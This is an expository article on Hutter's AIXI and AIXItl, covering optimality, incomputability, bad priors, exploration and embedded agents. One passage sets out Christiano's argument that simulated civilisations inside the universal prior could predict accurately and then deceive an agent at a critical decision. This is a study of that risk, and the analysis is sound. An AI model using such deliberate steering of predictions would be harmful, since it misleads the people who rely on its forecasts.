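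AIXI therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores when it expects the information to raise its later rewards, and stops once it is certain enough. How much it explores depends heavily on its horizon. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, earning only 0.2 per cycle, before it finds a way to earn 1. After 100 cycles, the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36. The second catches up only after 640 cycles.

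### Optimal on average

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when each computable environment is weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from the formula, which selects the actions with the highest weighted average reward. Other agents can still earn more in particular environments, as Genewein and colleagues stress. In the button example, an agent that always pressed right would do better than AIXI if B were the true environment, and one that pressed left once and then right would do better if C were.

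Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes every time, but the stranger responds to the thirteenth yes by shooting the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, with the universal prior serving as what a sensible player would expect before seeing any evidence.

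AIXI could also start out helpless, since it has no knowledge of our world. In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. It would have to learn to see, move and speak from scratch, and he expects that without a teacher it would run out of battery.

A second result, from Hutter, is that AIXI's forecasts converge on the true probabilities for the actions it takes. This doesn't guarantee good actions. In the example where the left button always gives a reward of 0.6, an agent with a horizon of one press will press left forever. It will soon predict every reward correctly but never find out whether the right button gives a reward of 1.

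The guarantees for pure forecasting are much stronger. Suppose the true source of some data has a complexity of 100 bits, and a forecaster who knows the source makes 10,000 errors. By Hutter's bound, a forecaster using the universal prior makes at most about 1,800 more errors on average. Hutter found that no comparable bound can hold for agents that act.

Hutter hoped for more than optimality on average. He calls an agent universally optimal if no program could learn or solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. In 2003 he wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and he gave supporting arguments but no proof. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI provably converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Hutter's 2012 survey more carefully attributes a result of this kind to a variant of AIXI.

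The survey also argues that AIXI would have most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, which is the closest Hutter comes to claiming that it would be strong AI. Planning is part of the formula, and AIXI's memory is perfect because it keeps its entire history. Logical reasoning isn't built in, but Hutter expects AIXI to learn it if reasoning helps collect reward. He concedes that he and others have proved only some of these claims. The case for AIXI's competence therefore rests partly on the plausible argument that if a short program captures how the world works, and logic or language would help earn reward there, an agent that considers all programs and plans should learn to use logic or language.

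### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same weighted average into a score for any agent. They collected informal definitions of human intelligence from experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ ranges over computable environments, K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight.

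Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. They could have discounted later rewards instead, but a discount of 5% per cycle amounts to planning only about 20 cycles ahead, and they wanted a measure without such a limit. They also weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because a very complicated environment can be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

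They can't calculate the score for any real agent, since K is uncomputable, but they argue that it would rank simple agents sensibly. IBM's Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A simple learner would score higher. It records which actions earned reward after each observation, repeats the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A version that also remembered its earlier actions could succeed in environments that reward alternating between two buttons, and one that looked two cycles ahead would learn to climb the slide.

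AIXI has the highest possible score, but this isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI comes first by construction. Hutter wrote in 2003 that proving this ordering reliably ranks agents by intelligence would also prove AIXI universally optimal. He believed the ordering was reliable but had no proof.

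It's also unclear how closely the score corresponds to human competence. Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in ours. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that humans might not score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for our senses. A machine could then outscore a human but drive worse, in which case it would not be strong AI in the sense used here.

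The measure also doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. It gives equal weight to two equally complex environments even if one rewards an agent for delivering parcels and the other rewards it for destroying them. A high score would show that an agent can pursue many different goals, but not which one it would pursue if it could choose.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines its weights. This doesn't follow merely from the weights being uncomputable, like Solomonoff's, because an algorithm might have found the actions without the exact weights.

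Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Someone could then build an environment that runs a copy of this program. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the copy predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on.

The trap is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say one in a million. AIXI by definition acts as the copy predicts, so it receives no reward. As it learns to predict the results of its actions, the average reward it expects sinks towards zero and eventually falls below one in a million. But the trap fits everything that has happened, so its probability is still at least one in a million, and a different action would yield a reward of 1 per cycle if the trap is real. The expected reward of that action is therefore at least one in a million per cycle, more than AIXI expects from its own choice.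 AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would take the different action. This contradicts the assumption that the copy predicts AIXI correctly, so the program can't exist.

This result also limits which environments AIXI can consider. AIXI considers only computable ones, and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, or recognise another AIXI agent in it. They cite Meulemans and colleagues (2025), who extend the theory to a class of environments in which universal agents can reason about one another.

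### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. For the halting problem, a computer can start with the guess "runs forever", run the program, and change its guess to "halts" if the program stops. The final guess is always right, though in general nobody can tell whether a guess is final. Mathematicians call a problem limit computable if some program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

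Harder problems require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Still harder problems require a stronger oracle, which does the same for machines that have a halting oracle. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems into these levels, where Δ⁰₁ means computable and Δ⁰₂ means limit computable.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it couldn't guide practical research. They calculated how uncomputable each version of AIXI might be, both for an agent that always takes the best action and for one whose expected reward is always within a small margin of the best. For comparison, they did the same for an agent that knows the probabilities of an environment that never ends.

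| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the probabilities | Limit computable (Δ⁰₂) | Computable (Δ⁰₁) |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ⁰₃) | Limit computable (Δ⁰₂) |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | Limit computable with the stronger oracle (Δ⁰₄) | Limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ⁰₃) |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, revised definition | Limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ⁰₃) | Limit computable (Δ⁰₂) |

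Exact optimality is one level harder to compute because of ties. Estimates for two actions might be 0.499 and 0.501 at first, then 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. A computer that keeps refining them may never determine whether the true values are equal, and the action it ranks first could keep changing forever. An agent that accepts any action close enough to the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter show that the margin can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses very little value.

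The original definition is one level harder to compute because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, as if the environment had ended. With an infinite horizon, that definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action earns 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and is followed by an endless future without rewards. Under the original definition, the agent takes the 0.01. The agent must also know which environments go on forever, and no sequence of guesses reliably settles this. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward, so the agent takes the 1, and a near-optimal version of the agent becomes limit computable.

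The table gives upper limits, and the matching lower limits are weaker. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof applies to the original definition with an infinite horizon and uses a universal machine they built for the purpose. For every universal machine, they prove only that AIXI isn't computable. Hutter's 2012 description of AIXI as limit computable was therefore a little too optimistic, at least about exact optimality, but it largely holds for the near-optimal version of 2015.

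Changing the agent's goal makes little difference to its computability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines agents that seek information instead of reward. With a finite horizon, these agents have the same levels of computability as AIXI with a finite lifetime. The exact version is Δ⁰₃, and the near-optimal version is limit computable.

A limit-computable agent is still far from usable. A computer could display its current choice of action at any time, and the choice would eventually be near-optimal, but there would be no way to tell when. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even the near-optimal agent isn't computable. In those cases no program could calculate how long to wait, because it could then run the computation for that long and find the agent's choice.

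Even if a brute-force planner were given all the probabilities and had nothing to learn, it would still have to go through every future up to its horizon. With two buttons and a reward of 0 or 1, each press has four combinations of action and reward, so 200 presses have 4^200, or about 2.6 × 10^120, possible futures. That exceeds Lloyd's figure for the total number of operations for the observable universe. Hutter's limited version, AIXItl, is computable, but its running time still grows exponentially with the length of the programs it considers.

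## Where AIXI's optimality guarantees fail

AIXI might not be a competent agent even on a computer that could run it. It is optimal only on average over the universal prior, so Hutter and others have looked for a guarantee that it would also do well in whatever world it was in, but most of their results are negative.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

We might reasonably demand that a learning agent eventually do as well as if it had known its environment all along. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this demand. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position, in every computable environment. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to achieve this on average over time, so it may keep making bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

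Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weaker standard. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showed that it doesn't, and that neither does any other agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and 1/4 to it switching to 1 at some later step, spread over the possible steps. It discounts rewards by 10% per step and scales the total so that receiving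 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

Trying the second action once at the start is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever work is now 1/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts working at step 101, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on and will never observe any evidence of this.

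### Building a dogmatic prior

The agent in that example had a sensible prior but was unlucky. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a universal prior can also prevent exploration from the start. They call such a prior dogmatic because it can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad.

Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button always gives 1. A prior that makes AIXI press left forever takes three steps to build:

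1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ.
2. Define a new environment, ν, which produces the same percepts as ξ as long as the agent presses left. After the first press of the right button, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Mix the two, with 100 times as much weight on ν as on ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is a universal prior too.

AIXI now gives ν a probability of 100/101. As long as it presses left, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can change these odds. If AIXI pressed right, it would expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, even if ξ predicted the maximum forever. Pressing left gives it 0.1, about ten times as much, so it never presses right and never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI will stick to the chosen policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more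 reward than a small threshold, here 0.01. They can make that threshold as small as they like, and the construction works for every computable policy.

On the universal machine behind this prior, the bias adds only seven bits to the length of programs for the ordinary machine. This hardly matters for a forecaster, because the data soon contradict any program that predicts them wrongly. But an agent that never presses the right button receives no data about it, so it may never correct the bias.

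This can drastically reduce AIXI's performance. If the chosen policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and score lower than random guessing. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is equally sensitive to the choice of universal machine. For some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum, and an AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary prior.

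There are exceptions. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead still succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishments cannot deter it. Agents like AIXI also become strongly asymptotically optimal if they plan further and further ahead and know that their world has a finite number of states and that they can always get from any state to any other.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One of Hutter's guarantees does hold for every universal machine. He proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this guarantee does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

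If a rival policy does better in some environment than a policy that always rests, the rival must at some point do something else there, such as climb. We can define another environment that reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent rests at that point and 0 forever if it doesn't. The resting policy does better in this environment, so the rival isn't at least as good in every environment. The new environment is computable because defining it takes only a finite history and one action. The same construction works for any policy and any rival.

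Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine. One could defend AIXI by excluding unnatural machines, such as one with a built-in punishment for pressing the right button, but this requires a definition of "natural". Markus Müller looked for one by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped this would produce a stable ranking, but no such ranking exists. We could instead require that the machine need only a short interpreter to run on some reference machine, but we would then have to choose the reference machine.

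As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This replaces the neutral starting point with knowledge of our world. It would probably avoid absurd priors like the one above, but it means giving up the idea that unlimited computation could substitute for such knowledge.

### Thompson sampling and the danger of exploring

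Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its calculation recommends. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Then it updates its probabilities and picks again.

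"A while" means long enough to cover most of the future that the agent cares about. With a discount of 10% per step, 29 steps cover 95% of it. The agent has to persist because some rewards appear only after it repeats the same action many times. Lattimore and Hutter use such rewards to prove that, with any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Once the agent has learned to prefer one action, they can define an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but gives a higher reward for repeating the other action more times in a row than the agent ever will.

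With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture. If a tenth of that mixture's weight is on environments where the right button is better, the agent will press it after roughly 1,000 picks. When no punishment follows, it can rule out ν. Leike and colleagues prove that, for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, on average, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible expected reward shrinks to zero.

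They also prove that the agent's regret per step shrinks to zero. Regret is the expected reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. This result further assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Asymptotic optimality doesn't require that assumption, because an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap is doing as well as any agent could from inside it, and so counts as optimal.

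Cohen and colleagues show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything forever, unless its real environment already offers nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose an agent tries some dangerous action only ten times. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which an eleventh try would lead to the maximum reward forever. The agent isn't optimal in that environment if it never makes the eleventh try.

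If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero as the tries continue. The agent can survive only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't harm itself can't do much else. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, and the Thompson sampler is either destroyed or incapacitated even where near-maximal rewards are available.

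Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI doesn't explore forever. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out enormously. AIXI would probably have made the same choice. Orseau's result therefore looks more like a sign that asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard for a world where exploring can do irreversible harm than like a defect in AIXI. But this doesn't excuse the agent with the dogmatic prior, which avoids a harmless button for no good reason.

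Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot when the task is flying. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor needn't be especially skilled but has to avoid disasters, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor already knowing something about the world.

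### Anvils and precommitments

AIXI's formula places the agent outside its world and assumes the agent will keep choosing actions in the same way up to the horizon. A real agent would run on hardware that other parts of the world can heat, unplug or crush.

In the anvil problem, a robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because none of AIXI's hypotheses describes that computer as what chooses the robot's actions.

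Some people think this objection goes too far. A program can simulate the robot's camera, motors and wiring in full physical detail, as long as the motor signals come from outside the program. In this simulation, an anvil that crushes the robot's computer also disconnects the motors, and the rewards stop. AIXI could learn to keep anvils away from that computer by observing them fall on other machines, though it couldn't learn this by experimenting on itself.

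Damage that changes the agent's decisions is harder to handle. If heat flips a few bits in the robot's memory, the robot may follow a different policy from then on. AIXI plans as if it will always choose the best action later, so it may see no reason to install a fan. It could still find a program that predicts the effect indirectly, for example one in which the motors stop responding to its commands or garble them whenever the computer overheats. Whether it would find such a program in time depends on what it had observed before the first serious fault.

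Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the problem with a precommitment game for AIXItl, which is computable and can therefore exist inside a computable world. To win, AIXItl would have to change its own program to bind its later behaviour, but its output controls its motors, not its code. For example, an inspector might read a player's program and pay $100 only if the program is certain to hand back $10 afterwards. Once AIXItl had the $100, it would gain nothing by returning $10, so the inspector would not pay it. A very simple program that always hands back $10 would get the $100.

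Commenters replied that the simple program wins because its designer knew the rules. An agent without that knowledge that could overwrite its own code would almost certainly replace itself with something useless before it had learned how the game works. One commenter suggested a safer arrangement: treat each output of AIXItl as a temporary program, run it in a language where every program halts, and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then change the robot's code, but it still wouldn't understand that it could die, and something else in the world could tamper with the backup. Like the simple program, this arrangement depends on a designer who knows where the dangers are. Soares accepted that someone could probably make a variant of AIXItl work, but he thought it a backwards way to study agents that modify themselves.

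### Letting universal agents into the hypothesis class

A related problem is that AIXI can't consider other AIXI agents, because they fall outside its class of environments. Its beliefs about another AIXI give no weight to what is really the case, so they lack what game theorists call a grain of truth. Simply adding more environments doesn't solve this, because the best agent for the larger class is usually harder to compute than the environments in it, and so falls outside that class too.

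*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) overcomes this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. It answers questions such as "Does this program print 1 with a probability above one half?", even when the program itself consults the oracle.

The oracle avoids the paradox that rules out a perfect halting checker because it may answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed and there is no contradiction.

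We can consider all environments whose programs may consult the oracle. The best agent for this class can also be a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class itself. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes, which include the agent. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and treats those actions as evidence about the universe it is in.

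Suppose two identical embedded agents must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because it gives an agent 1 more whatever the other does. But an embedded agent reasons that its copy will probably make the same choice, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior encourages this reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

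Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. The agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating doesn't make the copy cooperate, so the agent gives up a reward of 1 and gains nothing. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer, but their framework doesn't settle the dispute.

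No program can act as a reflective oracle, so nobody can run the ideal agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into behaviour that is close to optimal given each agent's own beliefs. But even an agent that correctly predicts everything that happens can be wrong about actions it never takes, so a bad prior could presumably still keep it away from a better option.

### Programs whose inhabitants shape the predictions

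Reflective oracles deliberately add other universal agents to the hypotheses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior already contains agents of a less welcome kind. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
2. Some of the inhabitants realise that beings elsewhere may use the universal prior to make decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
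3. Adding a short rule for where to read off data turns a simulated universe into a program that makes predictions. The inhabitants can guess which places are simplest to specify and write data there.
4. They write accurate predictions of what a user of the prior will see, which keeps their program in contention. When the user faces an important decision, they switch to predictions that serve their own aims.

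This matters only if such programs have enough weight to compete with an honest program, which simulates the user's own universe and reads the data from the user's camera. Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify the laws of either universe. The honest program needs another 300 bits to locate the camera's data within its universe, for a total of 800. The inhabitants write in a place that takes 50 bits to specify, but they produce many streams of data, each aimed at a different possible user. If there are 2^100 streams, picking out the right one takes another 100 bits. The total is then 650 bits, so the inhabitants' program has 2^150 times the weight of the honest one. If there are 2^300 streams, the total is 850 bits, and the honest program has 2^50 times the weight of the inhabitants' program.

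These figures are invented, but they show that the argument works only if the inhabitants can narrow down the possible users far more efficiently than the honest program specifies its camera. Christiano thinks they could, because they would ignore the vast majority of data streams, which nobody uses to make important decisions. It's hard to say whether he is right. The inhabitants would have to guess the user's physics and choice of universal machine, and they couldn't calculate the universal prior, because their universe is computable. They might also have no interest in the project, or work against other civilisations with different aims.

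Solomonoff's error bound provides some protection, because the inhabitants can mislead a forecaster only a limited number of times before it stops relying on their predictions. But a single false prediction could be enough to cause harm if it leads to an irreversible decision.

An agent is more exposed than a forecaster because the inhabitants could predict everything correctly on the path AIXI takes, yet predict terrible consequences for the actions they want it to avoid. AIXI would never test those predictions, so the inhabitants' program would work like a deliberately designed dogmatic prior.

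A designer could reduce the risk by choosing a universal machine on which our physics and the camera's location have short descriptions. That would shorten the honest program, again by using knowledge of the world. Limiting running time, which the universal prior ignores, would probably help more, because the inhabitants' program has to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves before it can make any useful prediction.

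## AIXItl: the version with limits on time and program length

AIXItl is a version of AIXI made computable by limiting the programs it considers to a length of *l* bits and *t* computing steps per cycle. Hutter introduced both agents in his 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

AIXItl limits the length and running time of policies, the programs that choose the agent's actions. It still rates them by the full universal prior, which includes long and slow environments, so the simulated civilisations that might manipulate AIXI's predictions remain in AIXItl's prior. Yudkowsky instead describes AIXItl as AIXI restricted to hypotheses of length *l* that run for less than time *t*, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also describes it as a limit on models of the environment. Both describe a design that Hutter considered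 and rejected.

### Why limiting the environments isn't enough

Suppose we keep only the environment programs of at most *l* bits that produce each percept within *t* steps. There are about 2^*l* of them, so a computer can run them all and calculate their combined forecast. But the agent would still plan as AIXI does, by going through every possible future. Hutter puts the time per action at roughly

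2^*l* × *t* × (number of actions × number of percepts)^*h*

where *h* is the horizon, so the time still grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent plans ahead.

The resulting guarantee is weak. The limited agent should do at least as well as a planner that knows the environment and searches every future by brute force, but it takes about 2^*l* times as long. In chess, a brute-force planner with a reasonable amount of time searches only a few moves ahead and plays very badly. The agent isn't guaranteed to match good chess programs, which prune the tree and evaluate positions. Hutter concludes that the agent would be useless in practice even if the factor 2^*l* didn't matter.

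Many interesting environments would also exceed the time limit. A strong chess opponent may need a lot of computation to choose a move, and accurately simulating the chemistry of biomolecules also takes a lot. Another weakness is that the agent starts its calculations afresh in every cycle. Hutter doubts that any AI system of practical interest works without reusing earlier results. He finds the approach more suitable for predicting a sequence of bits, where the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

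In *Computable Variants of AIXI* (2018), Susumu Katayama describes UCAI, an agent that needs no limit on program length because it considers environments written in a language in which every program halts. UCAI represents real numbers as endless streams of digits and calculates only as many as it needs. Katayama proves that UCAI is exactly computable, but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* objects that it still takes far too long to run.

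### Claims that need proofs

Every AI system, whether it prunes a tree or uses a neural network, is a program that turns a history into an action. Hutter therefore applies the limits to these programs. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the eligible programs and takes the action that one of them outputs. He calls this a "best vote", whereas the previous design used a weighted majority.

Ideally, AIXItl would choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal prior, but no program can compute this value. Hutter therefore has every policy output both an action and an estimate of the value of following the policy from then on. AIXItl considers only policies with a proof that this estimate never exceeds the true value, in any cycle and after any history.

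Such proofs are possible because a computer can approach the true value from below. It runs environment programs in parallel. Whenever one reproduces the history and then gives the policy a reward, the computer adds that reward, multiplied by the program's weight, to a total. If rewards are never negative, the total never falls, so a policy can stop at any time and claim the total so far without exceeding the true value. Hutter leaves out the division that turns weights into probabilities. If he included it, finding another program that fits the history but gives no reward would lower the value, so any earlier claim could turn out to be too high. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the divisor is the same for all of them.

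The full procedure adds a third limit, *l*ₚ, on the length of proofs:

1. Write out every string of *l*ₚ bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some policy never overstates its value. Put the policies that pass on a list.
2. Remove every policy longer than *l* bits.
3. Give each remaining policy *t* steps per cycle. If it hasn't finished by then, stop it, set its claim to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.
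4. Run all the policies on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept from the environment and return to step 4.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before the agent's first action. The policies keep their working memory from one cycle to the next, so they can reuse earlier results.

The two-button agent from the section on AIXI can serve as an example. Its possible environments, A, B and C, have weights of 8, 2 and 1 in units of 2⁻¹³. On the first press, A and C pay for left and B pays for right, so with a horizon of one press, left is worth 9 and right is worth 2. Now consider three policies:

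| Policy | Action | Claim | True value | Can a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Left | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Q | Right | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| R | Right | 100 | 2 | No |

P has found only program A. P always presses left, and it claims 8 as long as the history fits A and 0 otherwise. Q has found only program B. Q always presses right, and it claims 2 as long as the history fits B and 0 otherwise. R always presses right and always claims 100.

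Without the proof requirement, R would win every vote, and the agent would press right forever. But R's claim is false, and a false statement has no proof in a sound system of logic, so R never gets onto the list. P then wins with a claim of 8, and the agent presses left. P's claim is slightly too low because P missed program C, but the rules allow that. They wouldn't allow a policy that claims the correct value a million times and then claims 100, because the proof has to cover every cycle.

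Suppose the first press of left gives no reward. This rules out A and C, so P's claim drops to 0. Q's claim is still 2, so the agent switches to the right button. The agent can switch to Q because AIXItl kept running it on the real history, even though Q would have pressed right in the first cycle. The agent may follow a different policy in every cycle.

Hutter compares this procedure to a person who thinks of several reactions, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. He considers its actions no worse than those human thinking would produce, but says it takes longer because it finds its proofs by blind search and checks every short policy.

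### Theorem 14 and its price

Hutter's Theorem 14 states what the procedure guarantees. It uses an order relation, ≽ᶜ, which compares the claims *w* of two policies:

*p* ≽ᶜ *p*′ if *w*(*p*, *h*) ≥ *w*(*p*′, *h*) for every history *h*

Hutter then calls *p* "effectively more or equally intelligent" than *p*′. According to the theorem, AIXItl is in this sense at least as intelligent as every policy of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per cycle and has a proof of at most *l*ₚ bits that it never overstates its value. This is because every such policy is on the list, and AIXItl adopts the highest claim there.

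The theorem also gives three resource requirements. The example below assumes policies of 100 bits, a billion steps per cycle and proofs of 1,000 bits, and ignores the constant factors that the O notation hides.

| Cost | Order of magnitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | O(log(*l* · *t* · *l*ₚ)) | 47 bits |
| Setup, once | O(*l*ₚ² · 2^*l*ₚ) | 10^307 steps |
| Each cycle | O(2^*l* · *t*) | 10^39 steps |

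AIXItl's own program is short because, apart from fixed code for the logic and the universal machine, it only has to store the three limits. The setup takes so long because AIXItl has to check 2^*l*ₚ strings, and checking each one takes up to about *l*ₚ² steps.

Hutter's abstract gives the computation time of AIXItl as *t* · 2^*l*, and later descriptions often repeat this figure, but it covers only the cycles and leaves out the setup. In the example, the agent would have to act for about 10^268 cycles before they took as long as the setup. Hutter writes that the setup takes much longer than the cycles for any reasonable lifetime. A long setup is hard to avoid because a proof about a policy ends with a statement that contains the policy's code, so *l*ₚ normally has to be much larger than *l*. Searching proofs of just 381 bits, or 48 bytes, would use all of the 10^120 operations that Lloyd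 estimates for the observable universe.

Encryption shows how this differs from the kind of efficiency AIXI has. In RSA, a large number is public and its two prime factors are secret. AIXI needs very little experience to decrypt a message, because the public number determines the factors and a short program can search for them. AIXI's definition ignores the computation this search takes, but AIXItl has limited computing time. Hutter says that AIXItl would succeed in theory, but that no practical amount of time would be enough. It could succeed with a policy that happens to have one of the factors written into its code. For a 2,048-bit key, such a policy would be more than 1,000 bits long, so each cycle would take over 10^300 steps.

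Hutter expects it to be very difficult to remove the factor 2^*l* without giving up universality. His fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, which grew out of his work on AIXItl, avoids the factor in theory but replaces it with an even larger additive constant. He also suggests searching for policies and proofs more cleverly, for example with genetic algorithms or better theorem provers.

Past experience could help too. Achille and Soatto (2025) show that, for a solver that can check its answers, the best possible speed-up on a new task is closely related to the algorithmic information the task shares with earlier data. For instance, if earlier tasks supplied 90 bits of a 100-bit solution, only ten would remain to be found, and the factor could shrink from 2^100 to about 2^10. But the solver would then depend on knowledge of the world, which AIXItl was supposed to do without.

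### Good policies that lose the vote

AIXItl outperforms only policies that can justify their actions. If P in the example could justify a claim of only 1 within its time limit, the agent would follow Q, which claims 2, and press the worse button. Hutter doubts that a policy above a certain level of complexity could produce good actions without a process of justification. But he concedes that this process might not yield a usable estimate of expected reward in reasonable time. A chess master, for example, may have good reasons for a sacrifice but be unable to prove a numerical estimate of its value.

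Other policies fail because their claims are true but have no proof, or only proofs longer than *l*ₚ. Hutter's partial remedy is for a policy to check its own claim as it runs and output 0 whenever the check fails. It is then enough to prove that the checking routine works, however obscure the rest of the code is. This avoids a long proof but makes the policy slower, and the check must still finish within *t* steps.

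Hutter also worries about switching between policies. One policy may steer the agent into a situation that only that policy can handle, much as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game halfway through. He expects little trouble in environments made up of separate episodes, because a better policy can take over when the next episode starts.

Switching can do more harm than his chess example suggests. Suppose two cycles remain, and the agent knows its environment. Policy S pulls a lever in the first cycle for no reward, then presses a button in the second for a reward of 10. It claims 10 in the first cycle and 0 in the second. The second claim is far too low, but the rules allow this. Policy T rests, receives a reward of 1 per cycle, and claims 2 and then 1.

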